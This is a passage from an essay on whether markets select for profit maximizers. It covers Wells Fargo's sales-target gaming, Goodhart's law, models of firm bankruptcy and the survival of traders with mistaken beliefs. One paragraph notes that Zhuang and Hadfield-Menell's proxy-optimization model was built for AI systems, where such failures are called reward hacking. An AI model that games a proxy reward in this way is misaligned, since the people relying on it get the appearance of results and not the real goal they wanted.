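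The bank tried to check the quality of sales with a second measure, the funding rate, which was the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. This rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if their rate was below 85%. But employees could game this measure too by moving a customer's money into a new account without permission. The head of the Arizona region told one manager to keep branches above the minimum of 87.5% but warned of the "opportunity costs" of a 100% rate. Employees also gamed customer surveys by entering false phone numbers so the bank could not reach people who might complain.

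The unauthorized accounts had little effect on the published metric. Consultants working for the directors recalculated it without the unfunded accounts and the suspect accounts and credit cards that an earlier review had identified, mostly from 2011 to 2015. The metric never fell by more than 0.04, which is less than 1%. Unused accounts were a bigger problem, since up to a tenth of the accounts in the count had not been used for a year. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11, and the bank announced a record. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 0.04 of that rise came from adding another product to the definition, and the rest from accounts inactive for at least a year.

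### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to control something. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase. Manheim (2020) adds in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem before Goodhart.

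*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. All four occurred at Wells Fargo.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A branch that tops the sales ranking probably has good staff and has probably also been lucky. If skill and luck vary equally across branches and follow bell curves, a branch that sells ten more accounts than average owes about five of them to luck. Every inexact measure has this problem, which is why very strong selection favours the luckiest individuals in Talyigás and colleagues' model.

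*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds far outside it. A customer with six products may well be loyal to the bank, but one Wells Fargo branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and that number is not evidence of her loyalty.

*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Satisfied customers may open more accounts, but opening a second checking account for a customer doesn't make that customer more satisfied.

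*Adversarial* failure involves people with goals of their own. The bank's leaders wanted growth, while employees wanted to keep their jobs, and forging a signature helped employees do that without helping the bank grow. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a story about colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

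These failures need different remedies. Averaging a branch's sales over several years would remove much of the luck from its ranking, but would do nothing about forged signatures.

### When pursuing a proxy lowers true value

In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model of how a proxy can do harm even if nobody cheats. They had AI systems in mind, where researchers call similar failures reward hacking, but the model is general. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, sets out its assumptions:

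- The state of the world consists of several features, such as the number of accounts and the quality of service, each with a lowest possible level.
- True value rises with every feature. The proxy rises with some features and ignores the rest.
- Every feature uses up a shared budget, so beyond some point, having more of one means having less of another.
- The optimizer keeps moving among affordable states until the proxy is as high as it can be. Nothing is uncertain.

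Suppose a branch has ten staff hours a day. Staff can spend each hour either opening one new account that a customer wants or giving useful advice. The true value of x accounts and y hours of advice is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The branch starts with one account and nine hours of advice, and head office counts only accounts.

| Accounts (the proxy) | Hours of advice | True value |
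|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Pursuing the count helps at first, with true value peaking at five accounts. True value returns to its starting level at nine accounts and then drops sharply. Anyone who watched only the first few steps would conclude that the count was an excellent measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that once the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it ignores is at its lowest level. By their reasoning, a branch that still gave any advice could give slightly less and use the time to open more accounts, so its count of accounts could not have been at its maximum.

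Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a second theorem to show that the outcome can be worse than the starting point, which this result does not show. Under a technical condition, pursuing a proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that many features cannot fall that far. He also points out that the condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail in those cases too.

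Suppose a rule in the example requires every branch to give at least two hours of advice a day. A branch that pursues the count then ends up with eight accounts and two hours of advice, for a value of 4.24. That is below the best possible value but above the starting 4.00, so the branch gains from pursuing a flawed proxy.

Neth proposes two conditions that separate these outcomes. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible states always include more than the minimum of some ignored feature. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. The branch meets this condition with or without the rule, because five accounts and five hours are best either way. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were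 at the start. The branch meets this condition only without the rule.

The theorems concern only where the process ends, not how soon the harm arrives. Neth's most practical suggestion is to pursue a proxy until true value starts to fall and then stop, though he warns that the fall may be hard to notice. Regional leaders at Wells Fargo did notice the harm, and by 2012 they were regularly telling Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, that the targets were too high and produced worthless accounts. She had written in 2004 that a bank which rewarded daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", but she kept the sales model.

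The model fits the neglect of service better than it fits the fraud. Forging an account takes hardly any time away from advising customers, and they gain nothing from it, so true value can fall without any trade-off between useful things.

### Earnings targets at other companies

Many companies pursue a different proxy, quarterly earnings. Spending on research, advertising and maintenance reduces this quarter's earnings and brings benefits later, so a manager can hit an earnings target by cutting it.

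John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a paper published in 2005. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target, and about 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. 78% would sacrifice some long-term value to make earnings smoother, although two-thirds of those would give up only a small amount. The answers describe what executives expected to do and don't measure how much value companies lose.

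Later studies looked at what companies did. A company can raise its earnings per share by buying back some of its shares. Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund (2016) compared companies that, without a buyback, would have narrowly missed analysts' forecasts with companies that would have narrowly met them. The first group was much more likely to buy back shares, and these buybacks were associated with cuts in jobs and investment. Since companies just above and just below a forecast should otherwise be similar, this is fairly good evidence that the target itself changed behaviour. It is weaker evidence of harm, because some of the lost investment may have been wasteful.

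In 2009, Sanjeev Bhojraj and colleagues reported that companies that narrowly beat forecasts with the help of spending cuts and favourable accounting at first did better on the stock market than companies that narrowly missed without such measures, but did worse over three years. Selection by investors therefore seems to have favoured the short-term approach at first and worked against it later.

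Some evidence also counts against the view that short-termism does serious harm. Katherine Gunny found in 2010 that companies which appeared to cut spending or adjust production to just reach an earnings benchmark later performed better than companies that did not. Meeting the benchmark may have brought real benefits, or managers may have made the cuts because they rightly expected good years ahead. Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that if critics' decades of warnings about short-termism were right, American corporate profits should have suffered by then, but they were close to record levels. His argument counts against large and growing harm across the economy, but short-termism could still have done some damage while other factors, such as weak competition, kept profits high.

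So there is good evidence that earnings targets change companies' decisions, but only mixed evidence that they seriously damage those companies. That makes it less surprising that selection has not eliminated such behaviour.

### What the bank paid

In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and Los Angeles. The bank estimated that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorized. It abolished its sales targets. Its market value fell by about $7.8 billion in three sharp drops after the settlement and the criticism that followed.

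In 2020 Wells Fargo paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, including $500 million for investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Prosecutors agreed not to bring charges if the bank kept to the terms for three years.

The most unusual penalty was a limit on growth. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). Wells Fargo then had $1.95 trillion in assets (Los Angeles Times, *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses*, 2018). It expected the limit to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, 2018). Its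 assets shrank by 3% in the first year of the limit (*Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*).

The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years, but kept other parts of its order in force. In the third quarter of 2026 the bank made a profit of $5.95 billion and was still the fourth-largest lender in the United States (Shetti, 2026, *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income*). At that rate, it would earn enough to cover the 2016 penalties in three days and the 2020 settlement in less than seven weeks.

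### Why the bank survived

Wells Fargo pursued a bad proxy, the number of accounts sold, for well over a decade. It broke the law in doing so and was caught, but it is still one of the largest banks in the country. This counts against the expectation that selection removes firms that pursue the wrong objective.

Wells Fargo survived partly because it earned its money from real deposits, loans and fees, not from the number of accounts it sold. The worthless accounts cost it little by comparison. Federal insurance protected deposits, so most customers had little reason to rush to withdraw their money when the scandal broke. Regulators tried to repair the bank rather than close it, and let it keep taking deposits and making loans throughout.

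Selection between large banks is also slow. Fourteen years passed between the firings in Colorado and the first large penalties. Even the limit on growth worked gradually. If rivals had grown by 5% a year while Wells Fargo stayed the same size, its size relative to theirs would have fallen by about 30% by the time the limit ended. A 90% fall would have taken 47 years.

Inside the bank, selection was much faster and favoured gaming. Managers often promoted the employees who sold the most. The head of the Arizona region raised it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Employees who changed branches took gaming techniques with them. At least 30% of the Community Bank's staff left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015. If everyone had been equally likely to leave, only about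 one in six of the original staff would have remained after five years. The bank fired about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales misconduct, which senior leaders took as a sign that nearly everyone else was honest.

Selection could act on sales methods at Wells Fargo because employees sold in different ways, the most successful were copied, and high sellers were promoted. It rewarded the number of accounts sold because managers could see that number. Gaming could spread even if few employees were dishonest at the start.

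The penalties fell much harder on some individuals than on the bank. It dismissed more than 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016, nearly all of them from branches. The directors later dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank and took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. The bank survived by adapting under pressure from regulators, replacing its leaders and dropping its targets, whereas Friedman described better firms replacing bad ones. A large firm's survival is therefore weak evidence that it has been pursuing the right objective. Bankruptcy doesn't prove that a firm pursued the wrong one, since firms that pursue true profit can also fail.

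## Profit-maximizing firms that go bankrupt

Wells Fargo survived despite chasing a poor proxy for profit, but bankruptcy can be certain even for a firm that maximizes profit itself without miscalculating. Dutta and Radner (1999) proved this for a model of a firm with uncertain earnings in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. Their result contradicts Friedman's claim that the firms that last are those that behave like profit maximizers.

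### A firm with a cash reserve

The firm starts with some capital, y. Its earnings are random, with the same average m and variance s every year, and bad years are as likely after good years as after bad ones. The owner may take money out at any time to pay investors but cannot put money back. If X(t) is everything the firm has earned by time t and W(t) is everything it has paid out, its capital is

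Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t).

The firm fails for good when its capital reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts discounted. They considered using discounted earnings instead, but a firm that maximized those would never pay its investors anything, because every payout brings failure closer and adds nothing to earnings.

Suppose a firm earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. It starts with $5 million in cash, which earns no interest, and its investors discount future money at 5% a year. A dollar paid out is worth $1 to them, while a dollar kept in the firm lowers the risk of failure and is worth more when the reserve is small. When the reserve is almost empty, an extra dollar adds about $8 to the expected value of future payouts. It adds about $3.20 when the reserve is $2 million, about $1.28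 at $5 million, exactly $1 at $8.4 million, and less beyond that. The firm should therefore keep everything up to $8.4 million and pay out the rest.

Dutta and Radner call this threshold b* and show that

b* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the two solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0 and r is the discount rate. Here θ is about 0.046 and λ about 0.546.

The threshold keeps the firm's capital from ever rising above $8.4 million, however well the firm does, so a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. The firm has roughly an 8% chance of failing in each decade, and this risk does not fall over time because the firm never builds a larger reserve. At that rate, it has a 43% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, and it eventually fails with probability one.

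The result also holds if the owner can choose between safer and riskier projects. Close to bankruptcy, a profit maximizer picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, just as an owner who cared only about survival would. At the threshold, it picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, extended the proof to firms that grow by reinvesting, as long as returns to growth are limited. He also found that a profit maximizer may survive forever if something stops it from paying out money as fast as it earns it, because its capital can then drift far above the threshold.

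### Paying out less than the firm earns

A second firm has the same earnings but pays its investors a steady $500,000 a year. Its capital therefore grows by $500,000 a year on average, and nothing limits how large it can become. If w is the yearly payout, the probability that such a firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

With a net drift (m − w) of 0.5, a variance of 4 and starting capital of 5, the firm's chance of surviving forever is 1 − exp(−1.25), or about 71%. Most of the danger comes early, since the chance of a later failure is below 1% if the reserve ever reaches $20 million. A firm that paid out nothing would have a 92% chance of surviving forever.

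The next table compares the two firms at three discount rates, with money in millions of dollars. Both start with $5 million.

| Discount rate | Threshold b* | Profit maximizer's expected life | Value of its payouts | Value of the steady payer's payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.2 | 828 years | 40.6 | 19.0 |
| 5% | 8.4 | 116 years | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 27 years | 9.3 | 4.3 |

Firms with more patient owners keep larger reserves and last much longer, but every profit-maximizing firm eventually fails. Although a firm that makes steady payouts is more likely to survive, its investors lose about half the value of their payouts.

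The owner of the doomed firm considers the whole future, including every payout that bankruptcy would destroy, and so is not a short-horizon optimizer like the player who stakes everything on a coin toss. Extra protection against bankruptcy costs more than it is worth to an owner who prefers money sooner.

People seem reluctant to accept that trade. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave laboratory subjects almost exactly this problem, with a randomly changing cash reserve from which they could withdraw earnings. When the most profitable policy also gave a high chance of survival, subjects moved decisively towards it. When profit and survival conflicted sharply, they persistently kept too much cash. Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain this, because Oprea calculates in *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic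 Stochastic Experiment"* (2014) that the hoarders' earnings varied more than they would have under the best policy. The cautious firms that the model requires are therefore at least psychologically plausible, though laboratory subjects do not have to answer to investors.

### How cautious firms find investors

An owner who sacrifices profit must still raise the starting capital. At a discount rate of 5%, the steady payer's payouts are worth $8 million, so investors will provide the $5 million it needs unless other firms offer more. At 10%, the payouts are worth only $4.3 million, so nobody should finance it.

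Dutta and Radner describe another policy that works more widely. The firm pays its investors what a profit maximizer would, scaled down to the return the market demands. The founder would normally take the rest but leaves it in the firm as an extra reserve. If the firm is still operating when a profit maximizer with the same earnings would have failed, it switches to steady payouts below its average earnings. The firm is more likely to survive, and the founder bears the cost because investors still get the market return.

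This requires investors to accept less than the best firms could offer them, so that the founders of those firms have something to give up. Dutta and Radner show that this happens if firms differ enough in productivity. The least productive firm that gets funding has to maximize profit to get it, but more productive firms have some slack. There is also slack if owners can recover all the costs of starting a firm. But if there are enough equally productive firms to absorb all the available money, competition forces them all to maximize profit. They will all eventually fail, and new profit maximizers will replace them. The same happens if everyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Any delay in copying leaves room for some cautious firms.

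Now suppose that ten profit maximizers and ten steady payers start up every year, each with $5 million and a discount rate of 5%. The number of profit maximizers levels off at about 1,160, when failures balance new arrivals. About seven of each year's ten steady payers never fail, so the number of steady payers keeps growing. After 1,000 years there are more than 7,000 of them, and the profit maximizers' share of all firms keeps falling towards zero. This is Dutta and Radner's second main result, that after a long time almost no surviving firms maximize profit.

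After a century, however, the steady payers would only slightly outnumber the profit maximizers, and few markets stay the same for even that long, let alone a thousand years. The theorem also concerns the number of firms, not their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to dominate the population while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

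### Growth from retained earnings

Other economists have found that selection does favour profit maximizers. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson developed the best-known version of this argument. According to Blume and Easley, firms in the Winter and Nelson model grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The firms that earn the most grow fastest and take over the market.

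Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices change as firms grow. Each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or sell shares and must buy this period's inputs with money kept from the last period. A firm maximizes profit if it gets the highest possible revenue from the inputs it can afford. The owner decides separately how much of that revenue to reinvest.

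Survival then depends on the rate of return multiplied by the owner's discount factor. An owner for whom this figure stays lower than another owner's by a fixed proportion ends up with a share of total capital that shrinks to zero. Between equally patient owners, a firm with a consistently higher return drives out one with a lower return, even in a different industry. But a more patient owner can make up for poor management by reinvesting more. In the simplest version, an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 reinvests 95% of revenue. If the firm turns each dollar of inputs into $1.10, its capital grows by 4.5% per period. A rival that turns each dollar into only $1.08 but reinvests 98% of revenue grows by 5.8%, so its capital doubles relative to the better-run firm's about every 54 periods.

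The two models give different results partly because "profit maximizing" refers to different decisions in each. For Dutta and Radner it includes how much to pay out, and that decision bankrupts the firm. For Winter and Nelson profit means earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that earnings maximizers should win in a fully rational version of that model. Blume and Easley's model also has no random losses, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output, so reinvested money never becomes less productive at given prices. Selection for profit maximizers is therefore best supported where bad luck cannot ruin a firm and growth does not reduce its returns.

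Even then, the economy may not become efficient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms maximize profit in every period. One makes mostly good *x*, the other makes mostly good *y*, and consumers want the two together, like left and right shoes. If the first firm has too much capital, it floods the market with *x*, the price collapses and the firm loses money. The second firm then has too much capital and floods the market with *y*. With an elasticity of substitution of one third, which means consumers are fairly unwilling to substitute one good for the other, the first firm's efficient share of capital is about 54%, but its actual share eventually alternates between about 36% and 79%.

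A second example is worse, because the efficient firms can disappear. From one unit of input, the four firms produce:

| Firm | Good *x* | Good *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A suitable mixture of firms 1 and 2 can produce more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 can from the same input. But if consumers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, only firms 3 and 4 survive. Firm 1 earns about 11% more than firm 3 when *x* is scarce and expensive, but firm 3 earns about 50% more than firm 1 when *x* is almost worthless, because it makes more *y*. Returns compound, so firm 3 gains more on firm 1 in its good periods than it loses in its bad ones. A newcomer with firm 1's technology would lose its capital even if it started with a third of the market's capital. However, if firms 1 and 2 merged and divided their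 capital sensibly, they would drive out the other two.

A capital market could in principle solve this problem, since investors who foresaw prices correctly would never finance firms 3 and 4. Inefficient firms would then disappear immediately, without gradual selection. But if some investors have mistaken expectations, they may keep inefficient firms going for as long as their money lasts, so selection among firms depends on which investors keep their wealth. In one example, an inefficient technology disappears only if the investor who expects the efficient prices starts with about 99.94% of all wealth.

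### Rescues and takeovers

Dutta and Radner's firm fails because it runs out of cash, even though it still expects to earn $1 million a year. If investors put in $8.4 million at the moment of failure, they would own a firm worth $20 million, so they should rescue it unless arranging the rescue costs more than about $11.6 million, which is over 11 years of average earnings. If refinancing cost less, the firm could survive any number of crises.

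Dutta and Radner acknowledge that a firm might refinance after every crisis, but reply that the cost may rise each time until closing the firm is the better choice. They also suggest that investors who cannot observe a manager's effort may encourage it by committing to end the arrangement after large losses. Both are reasonable explanations for some bankruptcies, but they make the certainty of failure depend on how hard it is to raise new money, not on profit maximization alone.

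Takeovers threaten the cautious firms instead. Suppose the steady payer has built up a reserve of $50 million. At a 5% discount rate, its future payouts of $500,000 a year are worth at most $10 million to investors. A buyer could withdraw $41.6 million immediately and use the rest to run a profit-maximizing firm worth $20 million. The gain would be more than $50 million before costs, and it rises with every dollar the firm saves. The firms with the best chance of surviving forever are therefore the most tempting targets. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model. They expect takeovers to limit hoarding but not always end it, because proxy fights and the loss of experienced managers can be expensive. Those costs may protect firms with modest reserves, but they seem less likely to protect a firm whose reserve grows without limit.

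The owners may be better off even if the firm goes bankrupt, because at a 5% discount rate the profit maximizer's payouts are worth twice as much as the steady payer's. They can invest the money elsewhere, as Clark's whale owner does after selling every whale. In this model, selection among firms favours the steady payer, but selection among investors by wealth could easily favour those who take the money out.

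### Which firms close

Alchian and Friedman expected markets to remove unprofitable firms. Economists have often assumed that these are also the less productive firms, but a more productive firm can be less profitable. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. The more productive plant makes 110 tonnes and sells them at $9 a tonne, taking in $990. The other makes 100 tonnes but sells them at $10 a tonne, perhaps because it is closer to its customers, and takes in $1,000.

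Most data on firms record revenue, not quantities, so the second plant would appear more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that produced more from their inputs tended to charge lower prices, while plants that earned more revenue from their inputs tended to charge higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and underestimated both. Because demand matters as well as efficiency, an inefficient plant with loyal or captive customers may outlast an efficient one without them.

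Access to credit also affects which firms survive. *Firm Exit and Entry over the Business Cycle in Spain* (Magalhães and Rodríguez-López, 2025) covers Spanish firms from 2000 to 2019. During the boom up to 2007, cheap credit kept some unproductive firms open while productive firms with weak finances closed. The firms that closed produced about 19% more per hour of work than the new firms that opened. After credit tightened in 2008, closing firms were 38% to 45% less productive than new ones. Surviving firms were on average more productive than closing firms throughout, so selection usually worked in the expected direction. But the researchers estimate that without the mistaken closures, the total factor productivity of closing firms (their output relative to all inputs) would have been 3% to 6.5% higher relative to that of survivors.

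Financial crises seem to make such mistakes more common in some countries. In *Firm Exit and Liquidity*, Leibovici and Wiczer (2025) found that US firms with less access to credit were more likely to default, and that the gap widened sharply in the Great Recession. Default rates varied little with productivity. According to a summary by the Asian Institute of Management, Gerth, Briggs and Diaz found similar results for the United Kingdom, where highly productive firms were disproportionately likely to close after the 2008 crisis. In *Firm Exit and Financial Frictions*, Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez (2026) used US Census data on debt and closures to calibrate a model of the economy. In the model, removing obstacles to finance reduces the share of firms that close from 9.3% to 5.0%.

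These findings support one part of Dutta and Radner's account, since some good firms close because they cannot raise money. They do not test the theorem, because the studies do not sort firms by whether they maximized profit. A firm can also run short of cash after bad luck or too much borrowing, not only after generous payouts.

A firm can also disappear from the records without failing. In Japan, unusually, firms that leave the market are often more productive than those that stay, so their exit lowers average productivity. Using data on an average of about 237,000 firms a year from 1999 to 2020, Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026) found in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* that nearly half of this effect came from productive firms merging with others. Output per worker at the acquiring firms then rose and stayed higher. Counting those mergers as failures would make it look as if selection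 was eliminating good firms, when buyers had chosen them for their productivity.

Selection can get worse when very many firms close at once. In *Schumpeter meets Goldilocks*, González, Moral-Benito and Soler (2023) found that closures in Spain raised productivity growth when few firms were closing but lowered it when very many were. They suggest that a wave of closures can also harm viable firms by disrupting their suppliers and causing banks to lend less.

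## Traders with mistaken beliefs

Friedman thought markets discipline investors as well as firms. He argued that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders. Others added that good forecasters would grow richer, trade more, and so bring prices closer to that level. Economists long accepted this reasoning without formal proof, as Blume and Easley (2008) note in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*.

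Most of the traders in later models are optimizers. They choose what they expect to be best, but some of them have mistaken beliefs.

### Overconfident traders who earn more

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) studies "noise traders", who mistake worthless information for a reason to trade. In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. The price of the first never changes. The second is in limited supply, so its price moves with the noise traders' changing opinions. Everyone buys when young and must sell when old.

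A rational trader who sees that the second asset is cheap may still buy little of it, because noise traders may be even more pessimistic when she has to sell. This risk lowers the asset's price and raises its average return. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the asset than rational traders, so they collect more of that return. They lose some of it by buying when other noise traders are also buying, and if they are too optimistic, they push the price up so far that they earn less than rational traders.

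Moderately optimistic noise traders can therefore earn more on average, but as the coin game showed, a bet with a high average return can still lead to almost certain ruin. De Long and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have shown that noise traders survive.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) uses a second model to study survival directly. In it, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, but their trades do not affect prices. With some of these misjudgments, they almost certainly end up with a large share of total wealth.

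A mistake could also help the cautious coin player whose utility is minus one divided by wealth. If she believes that the coin lands heads 69% of the time instead of 60%, she stakes about 20% of her wealth, the Kelly stake, instead of 10%. Her optimism cancels out her caution, and in the long run she almost surely becomes richer than an equally cautious player with accurate beliefs.

The odds in that example are fixed from outside. Blume and Easley object that the prices in the 1991 model are too, so its traders are not really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, their demand would move prices, and accurate traders might then profit at their expense.

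Blume and Easley also reject the argument that noise traders can survive as a group because a lucky few become extremely rich. They show that the argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, the reckless traders' share eventually falls to almost nothing, as with the million players who staked everything on each toss.

### Complete markets and the survival index

A market is *complete* if traders can bet on, or insure against, every possible event separately. The simplest assets that make this possible are Arrow securities, each of which pays $1 if a particular event happens in the next period and nothing otherwise. If the only possible events are rain and drought, a share that pays $3 in rain and $1 in drought pays the same as three rain securities and one drought security.

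Suppose rain has a probability of 0.6 in every period, whatever happened before, and traders have logarithmic utility. A trader with discount factor β spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period and invests the rest. She divides her investment according to her beliefs, so if she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, she puts half into each security.

If it rains, her wealth is multiplied by β times her believed probability of rain, divided by the price of the rain security. Every trader pays the same price, so it cancels out when we compare two traders. The logarithm of one trader's wealth relative to another's therefore changes, on average, by the difference between their *survival indices*. The index is

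s = ln β − D(p‖q),

where p is the true probability, q is the trader's belief, and

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The relative entropy D measures how far a trader's belief is from the truth. It is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. A trader vanishes if another trader has a higher index.

The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient traders, only those with correct expectations survive, provided that some traders have them. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives in complete markets. Their proof assumes that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits.

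If the total supply is also constant, prices end up reflecting the beliefs of the trader with the highest index, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose two equally patient and equally rich traders put the probability of rain at 0.5 and 0.68. The price of the rain security starts at the average, 0.59, which is almost right. But the second trader's belief is closer to the truth by the measure D, so he drives out the first and the price settles at 0.68. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader destroys the accuracy a market gains when opposite errors cancel out.

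If the second trader's belief were about 0.695, the two traders would have equal indices. Each would repeatedly come close to owning everything, and the price would swing between their two beliefs forever.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives here, although players' attitudes to risk determined who got rich in the coin game. The reason involves marginal utility, the value a trader puts on a little more consumption.

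When traders can bet on everything, they trade until the ratio of their marginal utilities depends only on their starting positions, their patience and the probabilities they had given to the events that happened. If Ann has a higher survival index than Bob, the ratio of Bob's marginal utility to Ann's grows without limit. Ann's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because she cannot consume more than the whole economy produces. Bob's must therefore rise to infinity, which happens only if his consumption falls to zero. This is true whatever Bob's attitude to risk, as long as his marginal utility becomes infinite when he has nothing to consume.

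Prices explain this more intuitively. The coin player's odds never change, so a cautious player keeps passing up favourable bets. But in a complete market with a constant supply of goods, once accurate traders own nearly everything, each security costs about as much as it pays on average, so a cautious trader who refuses to bet gives up almost nothing.

Attitudes to risk affect the speed of selection, because more cautious traders make smaller bets against each other. If both traders have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of four, instead of one (logarithmic utility), the loser's relative consumption takes four times as long to halve.

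The result also requires traders to choose how much they save. When Blume and Easley compared fixed rules for saving and investing, the winner was a trader who saved at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divided those savings according to the true probabilities. This is the Kelly rule applied to securities. A rational trader with different tastes could lose to someone whose rule couldn't be explained as maximizing anything but produced faster growth.

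### Accuracy against patience

Suppose that one trader knows that the probability of rain is 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95, while another believes that it is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.98. The accurate trader's index is ln 0.95, or −0.051. The mistaken trader's is higher, at ln 0.98 − 0.020, or −0.040, so the mistaken trader survives and the accurate one vanishes. The ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's doubles about every 63 periods, and market prices eventually reflect equal probabilities of rain and drought.

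This supports Hanson's and Christiano's claim that selection favours patience, but only up to a point. With a discount factor of 0.98, a trader can hold any belief from 48% to 71% and still outlast the accurate but less patient rival. At 40% he would vanish, because his index would be −0.101. The advantage comes purely from saving more, so a patient trader doesn't need to predict the distant future well, or even the next period's weather.

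The next table shows how much different mistakes harm a trader with a discount factor of 0.98. The third column compares him with an equally patient accurate trader. The last column gives the discount factor at which an accurate trader would tie with him.

| Believed probability of rain | D | Periods to lose half of relative wealth | Discount factor of an accurate trader who ties |
|---|---|---|---|
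| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 3,345 | 0.980 |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 136 | 0.975 |
| 0.50 | 0.0201 | 34 | 0.960 |
| 0.40 | 0.0811 | 9 | 0.904 |

For small mistakes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so selection against them is very weak. An error of five percentage points hurts survival no more than having a discount factor of 0.975 instead of 0.98. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 loses half of his wealth relative to an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.98 in about 22 periods.

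Luck makes selection even harder to see. If a trader who puts the probability at 0.55 starts with the same wealth as an equally patient, accurate one, the mistaken trader has about a 29% chance of being richer after 136 periods and about a 6% chance after 1,000. If each period is a year, nobody would live long enough to find out which trader was right.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows. When investors had the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs could not survive in the limit, but when he calibrated the model, he found their elimination "excessively slow". When preferences differed even slightly, an investor whose beliefs were persistently and substantially wrong could come to dominate the market.

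### Growing economies

Small differences in preferences can matter this much because an economy may grow without limit. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, and the effect is stronger for those whose marginal utility falls quickly as they consume more. The number that measures risk aversion also measures how quickly marginal utility falls, and Blume and Easley show that it enters the survival index in a growing economy. They add that it would matter even without uncertainty, so calling this an effect of risk aversion is misleading.

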